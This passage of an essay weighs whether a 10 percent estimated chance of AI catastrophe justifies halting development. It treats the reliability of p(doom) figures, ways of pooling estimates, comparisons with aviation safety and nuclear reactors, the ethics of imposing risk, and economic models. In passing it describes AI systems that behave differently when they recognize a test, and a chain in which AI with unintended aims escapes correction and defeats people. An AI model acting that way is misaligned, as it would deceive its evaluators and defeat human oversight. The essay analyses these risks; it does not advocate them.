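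They don't object to a company or a private person acting on such forecasts, but they think a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. An official who grounds a plane has to justify the decision in a way that a passenger who chooses not to board does not.

### The criticisms of 2026

Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 prompted new objections, mostly about what a percentage conveys to the public. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a century of aviation data. Her article also shows how easily such figures change in retelling. Hubinger said "within the next decade", but she gives the date as 2030, which makes the claim much more alarming.

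Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the head of alignment science at a major company says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate. He compares this with the COVID debates, in which epidemiologists could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. He accepts that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should warn people, but wants them to do so without giving a number.

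Some people who are comfortable with p(doom) concede part of this. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the figure was the adviser's sincere estimate, because advisers normally calculate such figures.

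Leaving the number out makes the claim vague, though. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for numbers and deadlines because their predictions were too vague to hold them accountable. "AI could kill everyone" has the same problem, since a person could say it whether they meant one in ten or one in a million. It would be better to give the number and say that it is a guess.

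Harford is nevertheless skeptical of p(doom), and asks what such forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention and to build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. Even an accurate forecast can be little help in making a decision. Harford tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what form it would take. Their forecast might have been perfect and they still would not have seen laptops and game consoles coming. Likewise, someone who knew for certain that the risk from AI was ten percent would not know whether to worry about viruses, weapons or an AI that deceives its makers. This is a problem for line 5 of the argument, where people have to pick an action, but it matters less for line 4, where the number only has to show that the risk is too high.

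The psychologist Steven Pinker raises the objection when he dismisses Scott Alexander's odds of 25 to 30 percent as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) cites two other figures from Alexander, one in five and one in three, and remarks that both are higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He takes Rubio's odds from a prediction market, which will pay out in 2028 and show who was right, whereas no one will ever settle a bet on extinction.

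Pinker had made a different complaint in 2023, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that people who fear AI build a long chain of abstract reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the numbers mean nothing. A conclusion that depends on many doubtful steps is improbable, so his complaint is a reason to think the risk is low. That is also a judgment of probability, and Pinker needs grounds for it too.

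### Why ignorance does not imply safety

People who decline to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a homeowner can pay $1,000 for a repair that would certainly prevent a fire costing $100,000. If she cares only about expected cost, the repair is worth the money when the chance of a fire is above 1 percent. Even if she has no data about fires in houses like hers, she is acting as though the chance were below 1 percent if she skips the repair. A government that lets AI development continue is likewise acting as though the risk were below some level.

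This reply is correct, but the homeowner's choice shows only which side of 1 percent she is on and doesn't help her decide which side she ought to be on. She could also follow a rule that uses no probabilities, such as always avoiding the worst possible result. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further and argues that putting probabilities on rare or unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus.

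In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander attacks the opposite mistake, which is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that there was no need to worry.

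He also shows that critics cannot use past cases to prove that AI is safe. One person may count about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and put the risk near 0 percent. Another may count about a dozen times that a more intelligent species followed an earlier human ancestor and wiped it out, and put the risk near 100 percent. Some people call this "reference class tennis". Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably agree that neither argument is useful, but if so, the record of past inventions is no reason to think AI is safe.

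Shendruk also points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) answers this with a story about a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and nothing happens. If the patient then wants a larger dose, the false alarm is poor evidence that the larger dose is safe. A cautious person starts warning before the danger arrives, so they will usually have been wrong several times by then.

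Cowen has a better point than the one Alexander attacks. He says that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adapts, so people who think about the future for a long time tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is plausible, and a reason to lower one's estimate somewhat, but not to treat it as zero.

Alexander is wrong to derive a probability from ignorance. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50 percent chance of being true. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he rightly rejected listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each 1 percent, because the items on such a list may not be equally likely. A list of two items has the same defect. Catastrophe gets 50 percent if the future is divided into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 25 percent if it is divided into catastrophe,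 mild harm, little change and great benefit. Alexander says his own figure of 33 percent came from thinking about AI at length.

Uncertainty also counts against the critics' confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if forecasts in the area are so unreliable. He added that he did not know whether restricting AI was right either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, while Englander wanted policies that also do well if the risk is high.

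Another commenter raised the more practical objection that it is unclear which future a ten percent estimate describes. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it, and companies make their products more controllable in the normal course of business. The commenter thought this made the probabilities useless, which goes too far. Williams's 70 percent assumes that nobody slows AI down, and someone could ask him for a second estimate without that assumption. The difference between the two would help a government more than either figure alone.

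### Whether ten percent can serve as a floor

Supporters of the ten percent argument can grant that nobody knows the true risk if they can show that it is at least 10 percent. Surveys of researchers are not enough to show this. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half gave at least 10 percent, but a large minority gave less. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives even less support for a ten percent minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of its AI specialists put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent or lower, and only about a quarter put it at 12 percent or higher. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. These figures exclude permanent loss of control without extinction, but including it would have to raise most of them greatly to reach 10 percent.

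An argument about how the catastrophe would happen could support the estimate better. Suppose it takes four steps: people build AI far more capable than themselves, it has aims they did not intend, they fail to correct it in time, and it can defeat them. If each step has a 56 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56, or about 10 percent. At 30 percent for each step, it is under 1 percent, so Pinker's complaint about chains has some force. But disaster might also come by several separate routes, and six independent routes with a 2 percent chance each give a combined chance of about 11 percent. Anyone who claims the chance is at least ten percent has to argue for particular steps and routes, rather than just cite engineers' worries.

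Evidence from smaller disasters may eventually help people estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses and might extrapolate from them to the larger ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. The extrapolation is less reliable for AI, because an AI escaping human control could be a different kind of event from an AI causing an expensive accident. The project's forecasts so far put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050, which does not support a ten percent floor.

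A floor of 1 percent is much easier to defend. To reject it, a person has to be more than 99 percent sure there will be no catastrophe, and the critics' own case is that nobody has good grounds for confidence about this. This reasoning can't apply to every strange possibility, or we would also have to give aliens a 1 percent chance of landing in the next decade. For AI there is evidence of danger, even though nobody can turn it into a frequency. Companies are trying to build the technology, and many of the people who understand it best think it could be extremely dangerous.

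### Pooling five guesses

Shendruk thinks that combining the estimates of experts who disagree only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more careful point that combining estimates does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Even without a shared bias, the result depends heavily on the method used to combine the estimates.

If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the arithmetic mean is about 17 percent. A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The five odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.046, which converts to a probability of 0.046 ÷ 1.046, or about 4.4 percent.

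| Estimates | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| The same, but without the 60% | 3% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| The same five, but with one in a million in place of 0.1% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% |

Only the arithmetic mean is above ten percent, and it falls to 6.5 percent without the most worried of the five people. The geometric mean of the odds is instead sensitive to very low estimates. If the most confident optimist changed their estimate to one in a million, this mean would fall to about 1 percent, while the arithmetic mean would stay where it was.

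The right choice depends on why the five disagree. If one of them is right about AI and we can't tell which, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. If they all have the same evidence and make random errors in reading it, the median or the geometric mean of the odds is more sensible, because one extreme answer should count for less. The disagreement about AI seems to be partly of each kind.

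In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates plays down the mean, warning that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6 percent and thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. That could be true without settling whether to board the plane. A passenger who thinks the five estimates are equally likely to be right has a 60 percent chance of being on a plane whose risk is 5 percent or less, but the chance of dying in a crash is still 17 percent.

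### How much precision the argument requires

The methods don't all support a figure of ten percent, but every figure in the table is above 1 percent. That is precise enough for listeners who would refuse to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. But they still have to reject the view of most superforecasters in the tournament, and of anyone who thinks the risk is one in a million, and a survey can't justify doing so.

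Saying that nobody knows the probability can therefore help or harm the argument, depending on whom it is answering. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called ten percent "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". That admission is a good reply to someone who is sure that AI is safe, but it also takes away much of the estimate's authority. The original airplane question relies on that authority, because the engineers' warning is frightening only if they know the plane. In an honest version, the engineers would say that nobody has flown this type of aircraft before, that they cannot calculate the chance of a crash, and that many of them would guess one in ten. Most passengers would probably still refuse to board, though some would first want to hear why the other engineers were not worried.

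## The airplane comparison and its limits

The airplane question persuades people because several features of flying seem to apply to AI. The engineers built the plane, so their warning counts for more than a nervous passenger's. Everyone on board shares the same fate, nobody can undo a crash, and anyone who dislikes the odds can decline to board.

Sharing the passengers' fate normally makes a pilot careful, but Harris doubts that it does the same for the people building AI. In a podcast interview on 27 November 2025, The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, he read out a friend's summary of conversations with people at the top of AI companies. According to the friend, they feel they will die either way, so they would rather light the fire and see what happens. Harris added that some of them hope AI will let them live forever. This is a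 secondhand account of unnamed people, so it is weak evidence. Still, someone who expects to die of old age unless AI prevents it might accept a risk that a younger passenger would refuse.

The question also makes people take a remote possibility seriously. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no. Someone who says that AI will obviously be fine may likewise hesitate when asked to stake their life on it. That hesitation doesn't show that the risk is near ten percent, since Hansson would refuse even if he thought the chance that he had missed a bullet was tiny.

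### Ten percent and the safety of real flights

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Tail strikes and landing gear trouble were among the most common kinds. Eight of the accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died. Between 2021 and 2025, about one flight in 5.6 million had a fatal accident.

Some fatal accidents leave many survivors, whereas everyone dies in the airplane question. IATA's fatality risk measure accounts for this by weighting each accident by the share of people on board who died. In 2025 it was 0.17 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight every day would need about 1,700 years to reach a ten percent chance of dying. If one flight in ten crashed, airlines would lose more than 10,000 planes a day.

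The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, defines accidents differently. Its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 85 accidents for 2025 but only four fatal ones, a rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. Ten percent is more than half a million times higher than either organization's figure, so the choice of source hardly matters here.

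Regulators set an even stricter standard when they approve a design. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a system failure that would kill several people must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen even once in the working life of all airplanes of that type. When engineers quantify this, they use a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

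That number comes from British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the plane's systems. This left one per ten million hours for all such faults together. They then assumed that a plane had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

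(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

It is unfair to compare ten percent directly with one in a billion, which is a hundred million times smaller, because ten percent is the chance of losing the whole plane on one trip, while one in a billion is the chance of a single kind of failure in a single hour. The British allowance for all hundred kinds of failure over a ten-hour flight is one in a million, and ten percent is 100,000 times higher. Although the FAA also warns that its figures are aids for analyzing a design and not targets for the accident rate, nobody could certify an airplane whose builders expected it to crash on one flight in ten.

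Certification also requires more than a low probability of catastrophe. With narrow exceptions, the FAA requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives a reason for such rules in *How to tempt fate without inviting catastrophe*. He argues that risk depends on how easily a disaster could happen as well as on how probable it is. When Alex Honnold climbed El Capitan without a rope in 2017, his skill made a fall unlikely, but a small slip would have killed him. If one unnoticed flaw in one AI system could end in catastrophe, humanity would be in a similar position, even if the flaw were improbable. Someone who rejects the ten percent figure could still cite the FAA's rule to argue for several independent safeguards.

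Aviation regulators also have a way to handle risks that nobody can quantify. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the FAA considers it impossible to determine the probability of the scenarios its rules for some cabin safety equipment would have to cover. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A government that found every estimate of AI risk too unreliable to use could regulate AI the same way.

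### How AI differs from a flight

A passenger who stays at the gate loses a ticket and some time. Forgoing AI could mean a much greater loss, because people will go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. This difference weakens the argument. If a passenger would die within a month without a transplant in the destination city, boarding a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing would be reasonable. The loss also depends on how long the passenger has to wait, since someone who can take a safer plane next week gives up far less than someone who can never fly.

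A flight also offers its passengers little. Harris himself told The Diary Of A CEO that AI will bring cures for cancer and probably major solutions to climate change. Refusing to risk death for a vacation doesn't show what risk a person would accept for those benefits. This too weakens the argument, since people refuse the flight partly because the trip is trivial, not just because the risk is ten percent.

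Passengers can avoid the risk of a crash by refusing to fly, but refusing to use AI doesn't protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. This difference strengthens the argument. People who refuse to use AI are more like a family living under the flight path than like passengers. The airplane question therefore leaves out one of the strongest complaints against AI companies, that they are exposing people to a risk those people never agreed to take.

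Engineers can also inspect an airplane. They know what each part is for, and they can load a wing until it breaks. Axios reported that Hubinger said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Because there is no design to inspect, the experts' ten percent estimate is less reliable than an aircraft engineer's would be. But in aviation the maker has to show that a plane is safe, so a plane that engineers understood this poorly would not be allowed to fly.

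Even in aviation, the FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible, and lets makers rely partly on a disciplined development process that is stricter where a failure would do more harm. AI companies could try something similar, but it would be harder for them because some AI systems, unlike a wing in a load test, behave differently when they recognize a test, as Harris pointed out.

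Airlines have also become safer by learning from crashes. A decade ago there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights, a rate about 60 percent higher than today's. Investigators study what went wrong and recommend changes, although IATA found that only 63 percent of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met international obligations. Nobody could investigate human extinction. Companies can learn from smaller AI accidents, but they have to prevent the largest one without having seen it happen, which strengthens the case for caution.

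Boarding a plane is a single decision, and a passenger cannot get off in midair. AI companies build one system after another and could stop between them, so continuing now does not necessarily mean accepting the whole project's ten percent risk. If tests revealed four out of five dangerous systems in time, and companies then stopped, a risk that would be 10 percent without the tests would fall to 2 percent. This weakens the comparison, unless the experts' estimates already allow for such stops. But a drawback of building in steps is that if each of ten systems adds about 1 percent, nobody ever has to decide whether to accept a total risk of about 10 percent.

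The last difference is that competitors may continue even if one AI company stops. According to Market Realist, Stuart Russell says that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but that investors would fire anyone who did so alone. An airline can protect its passengers by grounding an unsafe plane, but an AI company that stops leaves its staff and customers exposed to what the others build. The total risk may barely change, and it could rise if the company that stops was the most careful. This doesn't make the risk acceptable, but it makes it harder to find a useful way to act on the judgment that it is unacceptable.

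Harris has replied to those who fear that China would go ahead. He told The Diary Of A CEO that they agree nobody can control the AI now being built, but then imagine that China could control its own. If China would lose control too, it gains nothing by winning, and its government wants to stay in control as much as anyone. The reply is partly right, but it treats control as all or nothing. If one country would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the other 20 percent, it matters which of them builds the AI. Harris concludes that the leading powers need an agreement, and cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

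In an airplane story that fitted AI better, everyone on Earth would already be aboard, and several pilots would be taxiing toward the runway, each refusing to stop unless the others did. Some passengers would be seriously ill and need a hospital at the destination. Almost everyone gives the same answer to the original question, but people would probably disagree a good deal about this one.

### The objection that there was no airplane

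In 2023 Sundin made a more basic objection, that there was no airplane and not even a blueprint for one. Nobody knew how to build AI that was generally as capable as people, let alone much smarter. He wrote that asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet.

This was a fair criticism of the 2022 survey, whose respondents were judging machines that did not yet exist, but it is much weaker now. In September 2026, Axios reported that the leading AI systems had made "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking ability and the capacity to speed up AI research. In Sundin's comparison, researchers who now give estimates are like engineers who have flown large aircraft and are designing the next one, because they work every day with machines that do much of what his readers would have found fanciful.

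Part of the objection still holds, because most of the danger is supposed to come from systems that nobody has finished. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, expects people to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". The Boeing version of the comparison fits such future systems better than the original did, since in Axios's version the head of safety warns about "the next generation of aircraft". Passengers could hear that warning, fly home safely on today's planes, and still object to the company's plans.

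Sundin's comparison also gives no reason to go ahead. If the Wright brothers could not have judged the dangers of a jumbo jet, they could not have promised that it would be safe, and nobody should have sold tickets for one until someone could make that promise.

### Other comparisons

People have compared AI to several other risky things. Which comparison they choose largely determines whether the risk seems acceptable, because each rests on a different assumption about what happens to people who refuse the risk.

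| Comparison | If people decline | If they accept and all goes well | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane that may crash | They stay safely at home | They make a trip | Each passenger |
| Russian roulette | They are safe | They are no better off than before | The player or, in Russell's version, somebody else |
| Untested drug | They stay ill while trials continue | They recover sooner | A regulator, then the patient |
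| Nuclear reactor | They get electricity some other way | They get electricity | A regulator, on behalf of the neighbors |
| Risky operation | They die of their illness | They recover | The patient |

Russian roulette is the least fair comparison, since the game produces nothing of value. The untested drug, which Harari and colleagues also mentioned, is a closer comparison because a drug might cure people. But a drug company can first test its product on a few hundred volunteers, who alone bear the risk, whereas a risk of human extinction can't be confined to a small trial.

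Russell has asked a version of the airplane question that includes no probability. In September 2023 he asked a festival audience whether they would board a plane that no one had ever tested, and added that even sandwiches were more regulated than AI (Fortune, 2023). A listener can refuse to board this plane without believing any estimate of the risk, but the question gives no standard for how much testing would be enough.

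A nuclear reactor closely resembles AI in who bears the risk, because a meltdown harms neighbors who had no part in running the plant. Reactors also bring benefits, though other power stations could supply them. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year. Extinction is far worse, so he puts its acceptable risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

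Russell's multiples correspond to an extinction risk of about 0.1 percent a year. The estimates from AI company leaders in the same article are much higher, at 10 to 25 percent, but don't specify a period. If the risk were 10 percent over a decade, or roughly 1 percent a year, AI would be one million to ten million times too dangerous by his standard. His conclusion therefore depends on people judging AI as strictly as they judge reactors, not on the ten percent figure.

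The operation is the comparison most favorable to AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers it to Russian roulette. An operation that kills one patient in ten is worth having if the illness is certain to kill, but not if the illness kills one in twenty. Anyone who uses this comparison therefore has to say how badly humanity would fare without AI, just as anyone who uses the airplane has to show that waiting would do little harm. The comparison also assumes that the patient has agreed to the operation, and it would be wrong to operate on a sleeping stranger even if the odds were good.

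### Gambling with other people's lives

Harris said on The Diary Of A CEO that he had heard that someone asked a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies about such a gamble, with a 20 percent chance that everybody dies and an 80 percent chance of utopia. The co-founder reportedly said he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". The host, Steven Bartlett, replied that a friend had told him almost the same thing about a founder of perhaps the biggest AI company.

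Both accounts are hearsay about unnamed people, and they may describe the same conversation, so the second does not confirm the first. Harris complained that "we didn't consent to have six people make that decision" on behalf of eight billion. His complaint doesn't depend on the story, and it applies to any company whose leaders publicly say there is a substantial chance of catastrophe and continue building.

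Smith gives an example of a gamble that wrongs someone even though it turns out well. A plays Russian roulette on B while B is asleep. The chamber is empty, and B never finds out. B has suffered no injury or fear, yet A has plainly wronged him. No amount of enjoyment for A could justify the act, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop it, and a court could punish A. The natural explanation is that A has violated B's right not to be subjected to a risk of harm.

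A company that builds dangerous AI and gets lucky would then still be accountable for the risk it imposed. It could reply that it offers the world enormous benefits, whereas A offers B nothing. That is a serious reply, but a benefit to the world is not the same as a benefit to each person who bears the risk. Hansson gives an example of an action that helps people overall but not the person who bears the risk. Gas is leaking in a factory, and the manager can send in a repairman who will fix the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying. Otherwise the manager has to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), but Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

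### Why a ban on imposed risk would forbid driving

Taken strictly, a right against risk would forbid driving through a town. Smith gives the even milder example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm has to be before imposing that risk no longer violates anyone's rights.

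The right could be limited to risks above some threshold. According to Hansson, Nozick thought that defenders of rights had no principled way to draw such a line, because they hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights and so already count small harms as violations.

Smith describes two further problems. In the first, the threshold is one in 500,000, and A picks one of 100,000 six-shooters, only one of which holds a bullet, before playing Russian roulette on B. The risk to B is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but A has still done something outrageous. In the second, A can dump toxic waste in a pond, which would give one neighbor a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two risks, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, even though dumping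 in the river has about a 63 percent chance of harming at least one person.

These puzzles hardly affect the ten percent argument, because a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies is high both for each person and for the group. They matter more to someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million, and too small for anyone to reasonably complain about. The case of the 100,000 revolvers shows that even a small risk can be wrong to take, depending on the reason for taking it.

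Another reply, from the philosopher David McCarthy, is that every imposed risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's stock when there is no time to ask. Smith objects that rights carry very little weight if a wish for toast can outweigh them. On McCarthy's view, an AI company would have to show that the benefits are large enough to justify a ten percent chance of killing the people whose rights it infringes.

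McCarthy also suggests that toast differs from roulette because the person making toast does not intend to endanger anyone. AI companies could say the same, since none of them wants a catastrophe. But Smith imagines that A's toaster is broken and a third party offers A a slice of toast for playing low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast, but the act is hardly any better for that. If that is right, a company that knowingly runs the risk cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not intend to endanger anyone.

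Some philosophers would let people impose risks if they compensate those who are harmed. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm finds serious practical problems with both this approach and risk thresholds, and concludes that the right against risk imposition may have to be given up unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Compensation works tolerably for drivers, who can buy insurance, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

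Contractualists judge conduct by what everyone affected could agree to. Requiring actual consent would give everyone a veto and create what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Contractualists could instead ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, but Hansson doubts that this resolves the question, because reasonable people follow different rules under uncertainty. Some would guard against the worst outcome, and others would accept a risk of a bad outcome if the average outcome were good enough.

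Contractualists can also compare each person's prospects before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. With AI, those prospects differ greatly by age. A ten percent chance of dying now shortens the life expectancy of a child with 75 years left by 7.5 years, and that of an 85-year-old with six years left by about seven months. If AI might soon cure the diseases of old age, the older person could gladly accept a gamble that the child's parents would refuse. Adding up the gains and losses on each side would not be enough to reach an agreement between them.

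Hansson's own solution is to keep the right against risk and ask what can override it. He rejects the rule that risks are acceptable whenever the total benefits exceed the total risks, because it lets some people profit from dangers that others bear. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a stranger's driving does nothing for the people it endangers. He proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because the people drivers endanger can drive too, and they benefit from living in a society that allows it.

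AI development could pass as well, but only if each person expected gains that outweigh a one-in-ten chance of death, and the gains were shared fairly. A company that forecasts great wealth for the world would still have to explain why a farmer who has never used its products is better off with the gamble than without it, and why her share of the benefits is fair when the company's owners stand to make a fortune.

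## Weighing a ten percent risk against the benefits of AI

A gamble that treats the farmer unfairly could still do more good than harm overall. Economists would check this by measuring the deaths and the benefits in the same units and asking whether another course of action offers a better balance.

### The price of 34 million expected deaths

The United States has about 340 million people, so a 10 percent chance that everyone dies means 34 million expected deaths there. American agencies convert deaths into money using the "value of a statistical life", the total amount a group would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying,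 together they would give up $13 million to prevent one expected death.

The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million in 2021, and adjusting for some of the inflation since then gives $13 million. At that value, 34 million expected deaths come to about $440 trillion, or roughly fifteen years of American economic output.

Americans could not pay that much, which comes to $1.3 million each. The value of a statistical life is estimated from choices about risks around a thousand times smaller, which people can pay to avoid and still have most of their money left. It is therefore a poor guide to what they would pay to remove a 10 percent risk, and an even worse guide to what they would demand for accepting one, because many would refuse any sum.

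The method works better for a policy that lowers the risk slightly. Cutting the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth about $4.4 trillion, or $13,000 per American. This reduction is still larger than the changes in risk that the wage studies cover, so people may actually be willing to pay somewhat less. But even a tenth of that sum would pay for a very ambitious safety program.

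Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the department's range, and discount the total by 7 percent a year for ten years. The benefit still comes to $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

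The estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of this calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That restates the estimate without giving much reason to believe it. On their cautious assumptions, the package would not be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. However, most of the money would go to defenses against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would be worth spending even if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 65,000.

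Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of the main calculation. A government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley would instead count whatever citizens are willing to give for the sake of people not yet born. At $5 per American per year, that would be $1.65 billion, which they think could pay for extensive refuges where survivors might rebuild civilization.

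All of this supports taking precautions while AI development continues. It is harder to say whether a ten percent risk is a reason to stop development, because stopping would mean giving up the benefits of AI.

### How much risk extra wealth can justify

The economist Charles Jones examined this tradeoff in a paper that shares its title with Harris and Raskin's talk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures how good a year of life is with a formula that economists often use:

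u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and γ (gamma) controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Being dead has a utility of 0. Jones chooses the constant ū so that the formula matches the value Americans place on a year of life today, which he puts at about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption.

If γ is 1, the formula becomes 6 + log c, and if γ is 2, it becomes 7 − 1/c. Both give today's average American a score of 6. Someone with ten times as much to spend scores 8.3 on the first version but only 6.9 on the second. As wealth grows, the first score rises without limit, while the second stays below 7. A person with γ = 2 who gambles their life for unlimited wealth is therefore risking 6 points to gain at most 1.

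Jones first considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Since a year of life is worth six years of consumption, each year of that risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, while growth adds 10 percent, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, their lives become worth more relative to their consumption, and society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

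With γ = 1, people reach that point after 40 years, having taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If they survive, they are 55 times richer. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start, because the cost of 12 percent already exceeds the gain. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to show how the tradeoff works.

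Jones's second model is closer to the airplane question because everyone takes the whole risk at once. In this model, consumption without AI grows by 2 percent a year and people can expect to live to 100. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking for various benefits under the model's assumptions.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year, and life expectancy of 200 | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, and life expectancy of 200 |
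| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

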